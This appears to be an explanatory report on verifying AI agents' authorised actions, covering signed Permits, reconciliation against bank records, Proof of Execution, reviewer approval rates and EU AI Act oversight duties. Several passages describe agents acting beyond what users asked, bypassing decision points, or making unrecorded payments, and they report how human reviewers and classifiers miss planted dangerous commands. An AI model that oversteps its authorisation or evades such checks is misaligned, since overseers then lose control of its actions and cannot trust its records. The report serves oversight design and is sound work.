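The method works because the bank refuses any payment without a valid number. In an advisory deployment, the bank would pay with or without one. The order is still proven for payments whose number the bank has checked. For the rest, the operator can show at most that its records match the bank's, and Bradley B requires such records to carry the label "correspondence-only".

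### Whether the approved action is the one carried out

The reference software for Permits copies the digest in the Permit into the Closure Record as the digest of the sent request. If a fault changed $480 to $4,800 after the last check, the two digests would still match.

Munoz admits this and explains that the real comparison happens earlier. Just before sending a request, the software checks the request's bytes against the authorised digest and stops if they differ. That check leaves no signed record of its own, so an auditor who has only the two documents must trust that it happened. Comparing the documents can still reveal a later attempt to replace one of them.

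Munoz has also narrowed the claim. In May 2026, the companion draft, *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, described the Permit as committing to the request bytes "dispatched after authorization". In Munoz's July version, the Permit commits to the authorised request, and the Closure Record supplies only a "recorded dispatched-request digest".

The reference software also has an advisory mode, in which it issues a decision and the caller sends the request with its own credential. The caller may send a different request from the one the decision covered, and the software has only the caller's report of what happened. It therefore grades its receipts on a four-step scale, from independently verifiable down to unverified, with a separate grade for outcomes that only the caller has reported.

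The recipient's record of the request is better evidence than the agent's own. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that an agent's records of itself cannot, on their own, give a third party evidence that the operator cannot later deny. If the payment provider computed and signed a digest of the refund request as it arrived, the auditor could compare two independent measurements.

Another approach is to issue a credential that works only for the approved action. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a system for cloud servers. When the system approves shutting down a particular server, it issues a credential for that action on that server, valid for five minutes. Just before the shutdown, it checks again that the server is not handling live traffic.

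This helps only if the cloud platform enforces the credential's limits, which He and Yu state as an assumption. If a platform cannot enforce them precisely, the system must add an intermediary that can, or issue no credential. For example, if a shop's payment provider offers only keys that work for any amount, the shop would need such an intermediary to hold the key.

A cryptographic proof of authorisation still needs evidence from the moment of action. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. The shop could prove to its payment provider that a refund met its fraud policy without disclosing the customer's fraud score. In the paper's model, each proof applies to one agent, request,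 context and policy version, and includes a single-use number and a time. A gateway rejects the proof if the number has been used before or the time falls outside the permitted window.

The agent's software generates this proof before the refund, from a description of the request, so the proof cannot constrain what the agent does next. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández therefore separate evidence of authorisation, which shows that a request satisfied a policy, from evidence of execution, which shows what the system did. They also separate both from evidence of identity. Evidence of execution has to come from a mechanism that operates during the action, such as protected hardware or signed receipts from the system that acts.

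The proof also cannot reflect facts that change before the action, as the student's score did in the grading exercise.

The prototype ties each proof to an agent and a plan but, unlike the model, leaves out the context and has no explicit policy version. The security arguments are informal sketches. Generating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took another 309, including the time to start the program, so authorising every tool call this way would be slow.

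*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) recommends reporting approval and execution as separate findings, even when the records of both contain the same digest. If the evidence needed for one finding is missing, that finding is "indeterminate", however good the evidence for the other.

### Whether any action is missing

Someone who reads only the log cannot see an action that nobody recorded. Munoz says a transparency log leaves this gap "relocated, not closed", and that comparing the log with independent records can reduce the gap but never eliminate it.

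Suppose the bank shows 10,000 payments from the operator's account in one month, and the operator holds 9,940 records of allowed payments. Matching each payment to its record gives a different result from comparing the totals, which suggests that 60 records are missing.

| Result of matching | Number |
|---|---|
| Payment with a matching record | 9,915 |
| Payment without a record | 85 |
| Record without a payment | 25 |

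The totals differ by only 60 because the 25 surplus records offset part of the shortfall. Eighteen of the surplus records might be approvals that expired unused, and the other seven belong to payments the bank made the following month.

Many of the 85 payments may also have ordinary explanations. For example, 30 might have gone out on the first of the month under decisions made the night before, which are in the previous month's file. Staff might have made another 20 through the bank's website. Another 22 might be repeats of payments that the operator had allowed only once, which would be a fault in the system. That would leave 13 payments that someone or something made with the agent's credential but without any decision.

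In a fail-closed deployment, those 13 payments mean that something bypassed the enforcement point, and the operator should treat them as a possible breach. In an advisory deployment, the agent may not have requested authorisation. Payments that match a refusal likewise point to an enforcement failure only in a fail-closed deployment.

A spot check would probably miss the 13 payments. An auditor who picks 100 of the 10,000 at random has about a 12 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

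Even a perfect match between the two lists would leave gaps. A payment through a second bank would appear in neither list. The comparison would also miss a deleted record of a refusal, because a refusal produces no payment. The auditor would need the hash chain and an outside checkpoint to detect the deletion. Many actions also leave no independent record to compare. If an agent reads a customer's file, the only other record may be the operator's own database log. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their architecture does not solve collusion among the operators of all the systems involved.

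He and Yu treat missing evidence as a failure of authorisation as well as a gap in monitoring. Their system continuously compares its own records with the cloud provider's log. Agents receive only temporary credentials for approved actions, so every change they make should be traceable to one approval, and any change without an approval should stand out.

### What Proof of Execution proves

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), by two researchers at the company AlphaBitCore, combines several of these claims in a single test. Its validator examines a contract that sets out what an agent may do, a signed sequence of events, and the information needed to replay those events. It accepts an execution if these parts are well formed and pass five checks.

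| What the validator checks | What it is meant to guarantee |
|---|---|
| The run begins with a signed authorisation under a contract in force | No action took effect without authorisation |
| Every recorded effect has a signed decision that allows it | Every effect stayed within the permitted scope |
| No recorded effect follows from a refusal | Refused actions changed nothing |
| The signatures, hash chain and sequence numbers are consistent | The record is an unaltered account of what happened |
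| The declared inputs match those kept for replay | Replay gives the same result |

The guarantees are about what actually happened, but the validator can check only the records. Suppose an agent has permission to look up two weeks of share prices and then tries to place an order, which the decision point refuses. The validator rejects the records if they show a trade following from the refusal, but they can pass every check if the agent placed the order by another route and nobody recorded it.

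Rhodes and Kang prove an upper limit on the chance that an attacker produces records that pass the checks but violate a guarantee:

```
chance ≤ chance of breaking the cryptography + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock
```

The cryptographic term is negligible if attackers cannot forge signatures or find two texts with the same digest. The other terms are the chances that an effect goes unrecorded (ε_tc), that the agent uses an undeclared input (ε_dep), and that the recorder's clock runs backwards (ε_clock). The result also assumes a single logical decision point and uncompromised signing keys for the decision point and the recorder.

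Rhodes and Kang give no values for the three ε terms. If a forgotten credential gives an attacker a 1 per cent chance of making an unrecorded payment, the limit cannot be lower than 1 per cent, however strong the signatures are. They acknowledge that the last step of the proof is little more than adding up the probabilities of the possible failures, and that the proof's substance is in its assumptions.

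To support the assumption that no effect goes unrecorded, the paper offers a design that an organisation can check. Only one component has credentials that can make lasting changes, and it must get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each change. If nobody has compromised the recorder's key, every change has an earlier record. An advisory deployment cannot meet these conditions if the agent has its own working credential. The shop would also fail to meet them if its owner could issue refunds through the provider's website.

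The design guarantees that every change has a record, but a record doesn't prove that the change happened. If the component crashes after receiving the acknowledgement, the records may show a refund that never went out. The shop would need the provider's statement to check whether the refund was made.

Rhodes and Kang tested the validator on records with altered, reordered or deleted events, and on records of actions that had bypassed the decision point. It rejected all of them in 10,000 trials for each type of attack, and accepted every untouched record. They say the results confirm that the mechanism works, but not that it is secure. The bypassing actions all appeared in the records, so the test did not cover the harder case of an action that leaves no trace.

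### Whether the decision was right

The coffee-machine refund may have been a mistake even if its record passes every test so far. The machine may have worked and the customer lied, somebody may have entered the wrong limit when turning the written policy into rules, or the policy itself may be bad. Replaying the decision would only give the same verdict again.

The papers with the most formal proofs agree that a valid authorisation record does not prove that an action was harmless or a decision correct. Rhodes and Kang write that if a contract authorises harmful actions, the resulting execution is harmful but still valid. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández warn that a valid proof may support a wrong decision if the encoded policy differs from the one the organisation intended.

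He and Yu try to make wrong decisions less likely by requiring several evaluators to agree. Their prototype has seven evaluators in five classes, which cover written policy, dependencies between systems, risk, simulated effects and referral to a person. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three. A policy evaluator might approve shutting down a server that looks idle, while a dependency evaluator detects that another service relies on it. The record keeps any such disagreement, which can help a later reviewer.

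However, all the evaluators receive the same description of the proposed change, so an error in it can mislead them all. He and Yu accept that an approved action may not be the best one and that their system cannot guarantee a well-designed policy.

Strict enforcement can make a bad rule more harmful. If the shop mistakenly sets its refund limit too low, a fail-closed deployment refuses every refund above the limit, while an advisory one still lets staff pay them.

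To find out whether the refund was right, somebody in the returns department has to test the coffee machine, and somebody who knows the written policy has to check the rule against it. If the rule is wrong, the shop can use its records to find the other customers whose refunds it decided under the same version of the rule.

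## Whether a recorded approval is human oversight, and what the law requires

When the shop's software holds a $620 refund, a supervisor decides whether to pay it, and the authorisation record contains her name. A good record ties her approval to this exact refund, but it doesn't show whether she read the complaint first.

There is a good case for calling such an exact approval real control. The refund waits until she agrees, and she can consider facts that no rule covers, such as four other broken appliances the same customer has reported this year. Kaptein and colleagues accept that a person who sees what an agent has done so far can use judgement that no policy function can replicate.

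They still regard approval as one step that a governance system can use, not as the whole system. A large group of agents produces more requests than people can properly review. An agent may have broken a rule before it asks for approval, or an attacker may have led it to that point through a series of harmless-looking steps. A reviewer with a lot to read and little time may approve the request without properly checking it.

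Suppose one supervisor has to approve all 212 of yesterday's refunds. Reviewing each for two minutes would take her just over seven hours. She could instead spend ten seconds on each and finish in 35 minutes, and the signatures on her approvals would be just as valid. Kaptein and colleagues propose having software judge each request first and send her only those that need a person, along with the relevant history.

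### How often people approve

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent.

Such an approval rate cannot show whether people are paying attention. If three requests in every 100 are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent, and so does someone who refuses three at random. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to say no. But people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

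A better test is to show people a request known to be bad. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. They gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions. The following breakdown is derived from Anthropic's published totals.

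| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain that decline, though the testers who saw so many prompts may have differed from the others.

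The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that a model escalated. A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

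| When people had to decide | Requests for the seven extra actions | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| For every action | 238 | 96 (40.3%) |
| When a model escalated the action | 308 | 142 (46.1%) |
| When their own rule was "ask" | 199 | 133 (66.8%) |

People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. In that group, 148 extra actions went ahead. A person had approved 133 of these, and software could have produced a flawless authorisation record for each one.

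An action outside the request may still be wanted. One of the seven was a 12-dollar travel insurance policy, which some participants may have been glad to have. People were also selective in what they approved. In the group that decided on every action, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport, but only 35 per cent let it read private messages. The comparison between groups is also imperfect, because Yan recruited some participants only for the rule-writing group, after the random assignment.

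All three groups reported a high sense of control, even though the rule-writers let through the most extra actions. A company that asked its reviewers whether they felt in control would therefore learn little about how well they reviewed.

### What the reviewer can see

A record can identify exactly which action a user approved even if the user did not understand what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the script contains. A digest of this command would identify it exactly but would not show the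 approver its effect.

The approval should therefore cover a description of the effect, like the list of predicted effects in the UT Austin exercise. It would also help to record what was on the supervisor's screen, because she could judge only what she saw.

Recording how hard the reviewer worked has limited use, because a reviewer can work hard and still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied substantially.

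Companies should be careful about treating past approvals as a sign of trust. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who approve the same thing repeatedly may do so from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If the shop's software stopped requesting approval for a type of refund after ten approvals in a row, it might be granting standing permission only because a tired supervisor kept clicking "approve".

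The shop could measure its own reviewers by adapting Anthropic's test. The software would occasionally put a request that breaks the written policy into the supervisor's queue, and make sure no money moved if she approved it. If she caught 18 out of 20, the shop would have some evidence that her other approvals reflected real review. If she caught only three, the shop should send her fewer requests or show her better information.

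### Passing authority down a chain

A supervisor's approval may also let one agent pass work to another. An auditor then needs to know that no agent in the chain passed on more authority than it had. Munoz covers this with parent and child Permits. The child Permit must identify its parent cryptographically, commit to a description of its own authority, and name a comparator profile, which is a set of fixed rules for comparing that description with the parent's.

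Suppose the shop authorises a service agent to issue refunds. The service agent delegates to a returns agent, which delegates the coffee-machine refund to a payments agent. The values below are illustrative.

| | Permit A: service agent | Permit B: returns agent | Permit C: payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | None | A | B |
| Most it may refund at once | $2,000 | $500 | $480 |
| Valid until | 18:00 | 12:00 | 10:30 |
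| Check against parent | Not needed | 500 ≤ 2,000 and 12:00 is before 18:00: pass | 480 ≤ 500 and 10:30 is before 12:00: pass |

Suppose Permit C has a limit of 600 dollars. The check fails because that is above the 500 dollars in Permit B, even though it is below the 2,000 in Permit A. An auditor who compared only Permits A and C would miss this. If the shop has lost Permit B, the auditor cannot compare the limits at that link, and Munoz's rules forbid reporting the check as successful.

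The result covers only the fields in the comparator profile. If the profile compared amounts but not expiry times, a Permit C that remained valid until next Friday would pass. Munoz says the published profile for Keel's software compares fewer fields than the software enforces, so an outsider can confirm only part of what the software checks.

The comparison also covers only one child Permit at a time. If the 500 dollars in Permit B were a total budget, the returns agent could issue ten child Permits for 500 dollars each. Each would be no broader than its parent, but together they would allow 5,000 dollars of refunds. Preventing this requires a running total across all the children.

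The opposite error is to forbid agents to delegate at all. Bucci warns that people then share credentials, which gives the second agent all of the first agent's access (*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation).

Even a properly narrowed chain may start with someone who had no authority to approve anything. Munoz lets a Permit point to a separate record of whether a named officer had valid authority over the decision. But checking the Permit under Munoz's rules confirms only that the pointer is well formed and, if the checker retrieves the record, that its digest matches, not that the officer had the authority.

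### Authority that has lapsed

Bucci mainly argues that valid authority can become invalid before an agent uses it. Suppose the shop authorises an agent one morning to refund everyone affected by a product recall. The manufacturer cancels the recall that evening, but the agent's credential renews automatically overnight. The agent still has a valid credential for a task that no longer has a purpose. Bucci calls this "ghost execution".

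A short expiry limits the harm if renewal isn't automatic. Bucci's stricter principle is that authority should end when its justification ends, even if it hasn't expired. Applying that principle here would require the decision point to check the status of the recall as well as the amount and the credential.

Sometimes the person who granted the authority can no longer withdraw it. Suppose a woman lets an agent pay her household bills and then has a stroke. Each payment is within the limit she set, and her original approval is genuine. A revocation system does not help, because she cannot send the message it requires.

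Bucci wants software to check whether the person can still take part in decisions, and distinguishes five conditions.

| The person is | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Present and capable | Follow current instructions |
| Away for a while, as expected | Continue within the limits already set |
| Present but impaired | Only what the person approved in advance for this condition; new instructions wait |
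| Unresponsive | Act under someone the person named beforehand |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under a legally designated authority, guided by the person's earlier wishes |

The problem is real, but the proposed check would be hard to build because the software would have to infer a person's condition from signs such as presence, responsiveness and changes in behaviour. A false alarm could stop a healthy person from giving instructions about her own money, and the monitoring would be intrusive. Bucci leaves open who would have the authority to decide that somebody is impaired. A more modest measure would name a second person who can revoke the authority, and suspend large payments if the first person misses a regular confirmation.

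No required field in Munoz's Permit covers the person's condition, so payment records from after the stroke would look exactly like those from before it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging and human oversight requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and systems connected with products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside both groups. An agent that assesses loan applications for a bank would be a better example of a high-risk system. The Act calls the company that develops such a system the provider and the bank that uses it the deployer.

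Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* says the logs' purposes include identifying risks and supporting monitoring after the system goes on the market. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

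Article 14 covers human oversight. In the European Commission's *Article 14* text, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
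- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

Article 26 covers deployers. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also monitor the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) gives the same minimum for the logs that providers keep under Article 19.

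None of these articles requires a signed decision record for every action. The closest requirement is in Article 14 and covers certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. For other systems, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that approval before an action is necessary only if the risk assessment shows that the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. Approval might therefore be necessary if the bank's agent could send customers refusals that were hard to undo.

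A recorded approval does not satisfy Article 14 by itself either. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log may meet part of the recording duty and still fail to support oversight, and that even a well-structured record is only evidence towards meeting the duty. Kaptein and colleagues say that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. That seems too generous, because the text requires *effective* oversight and mentions automation bias. A bank whose reviewer approved 2,000 loan decisions a day without reading them would struggle to meet the wording as well as the purpose.

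Approval records can also lead to the wrong person being blamed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented. For example, if a bank gave a reviewer ten seconds to decide on a loan refusal, it could still use her signature as evidence that she was responsible.

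### The case for evidence on each action

*Article 14 at runtime* argues that companies must be able to show oversight of each of an agent's actions. It is a reader's post on Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission, and does not represent the Commission's view. The post argues that the duty of effective oversight applies to each action because an agent can pass every test before deployment and still cause harm through its tool calls. It calls for every consequential action to be permitted, refused or referred to a person, with the reason recorded.

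The post is right that approving a model before launch is not enough, since Article 14 concerns the period of use. But Article 14 does not specify how detailed the evidence must be. Its closest wording, "in any particular situation", describes a power to override the system, not a duty to record every occasion on which someone could have done so. The post also describes Article 14 as obliging deployers, but the article's main duty concerns how providers design the system, and deployers' own duties are in Article 26. The post's main example, an agent that reads, exports and then deletes data, supports judging sequences of actions at least as much as recording single ones.

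In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that the first question should be why anyone gave one agent permission to read, export and delete the same data. Wehrung adds that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, replies that banks do score every transaction and send a small fraction to people for review. Sirkkavaara argues that without evidence of what the agent did, outsiders have only the deployer's word that the permissions were justified.

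*AI Agents Under EU Law* makes the argument more carefully, saying that without continuous records of how people used their authority over individual actions, a provider cannot demonstrate that oversight took place. This is persuasive for actions that need a person's approval, because a training certificate doesn't show that anyone reviewed a particular loan. For other actions, a bank might show effective oversight by sampling decisions, testing its reviewers and documenting the times they intervened. Decision records would make that evidence easier to check, but the text of the Act leaves room for other methods.

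The bank has time to prepare, because these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rules start to apply to Annex III systems, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page gives 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Papers from before the change, including the one by Kaptein and colleagues, still give August 2026.

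### Standards and guidance outside the Act

In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a paper from April, describes a request for information on subjects including planted instructions, governance controls and agent identity, with comments due by 9 March. The request does not require anyone to keep authorisation records, though the responses may influence later standards.

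European standards bodies are drafting standards on logging and human oversight to support the AI Act. The standards could specify how detailed the records should be, which the Act leaves open.

The most specific request for such records comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a requirement in OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard for audit logs of "security-critical proactive actions". The logs should record the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision's outcome. These fields cover much of an authorisation record, but the requirement does not mention the policy version or say that software must store the entry before the action. The standard is also voluntary, so a company has to follow it only if a contract or a regulator requires it.
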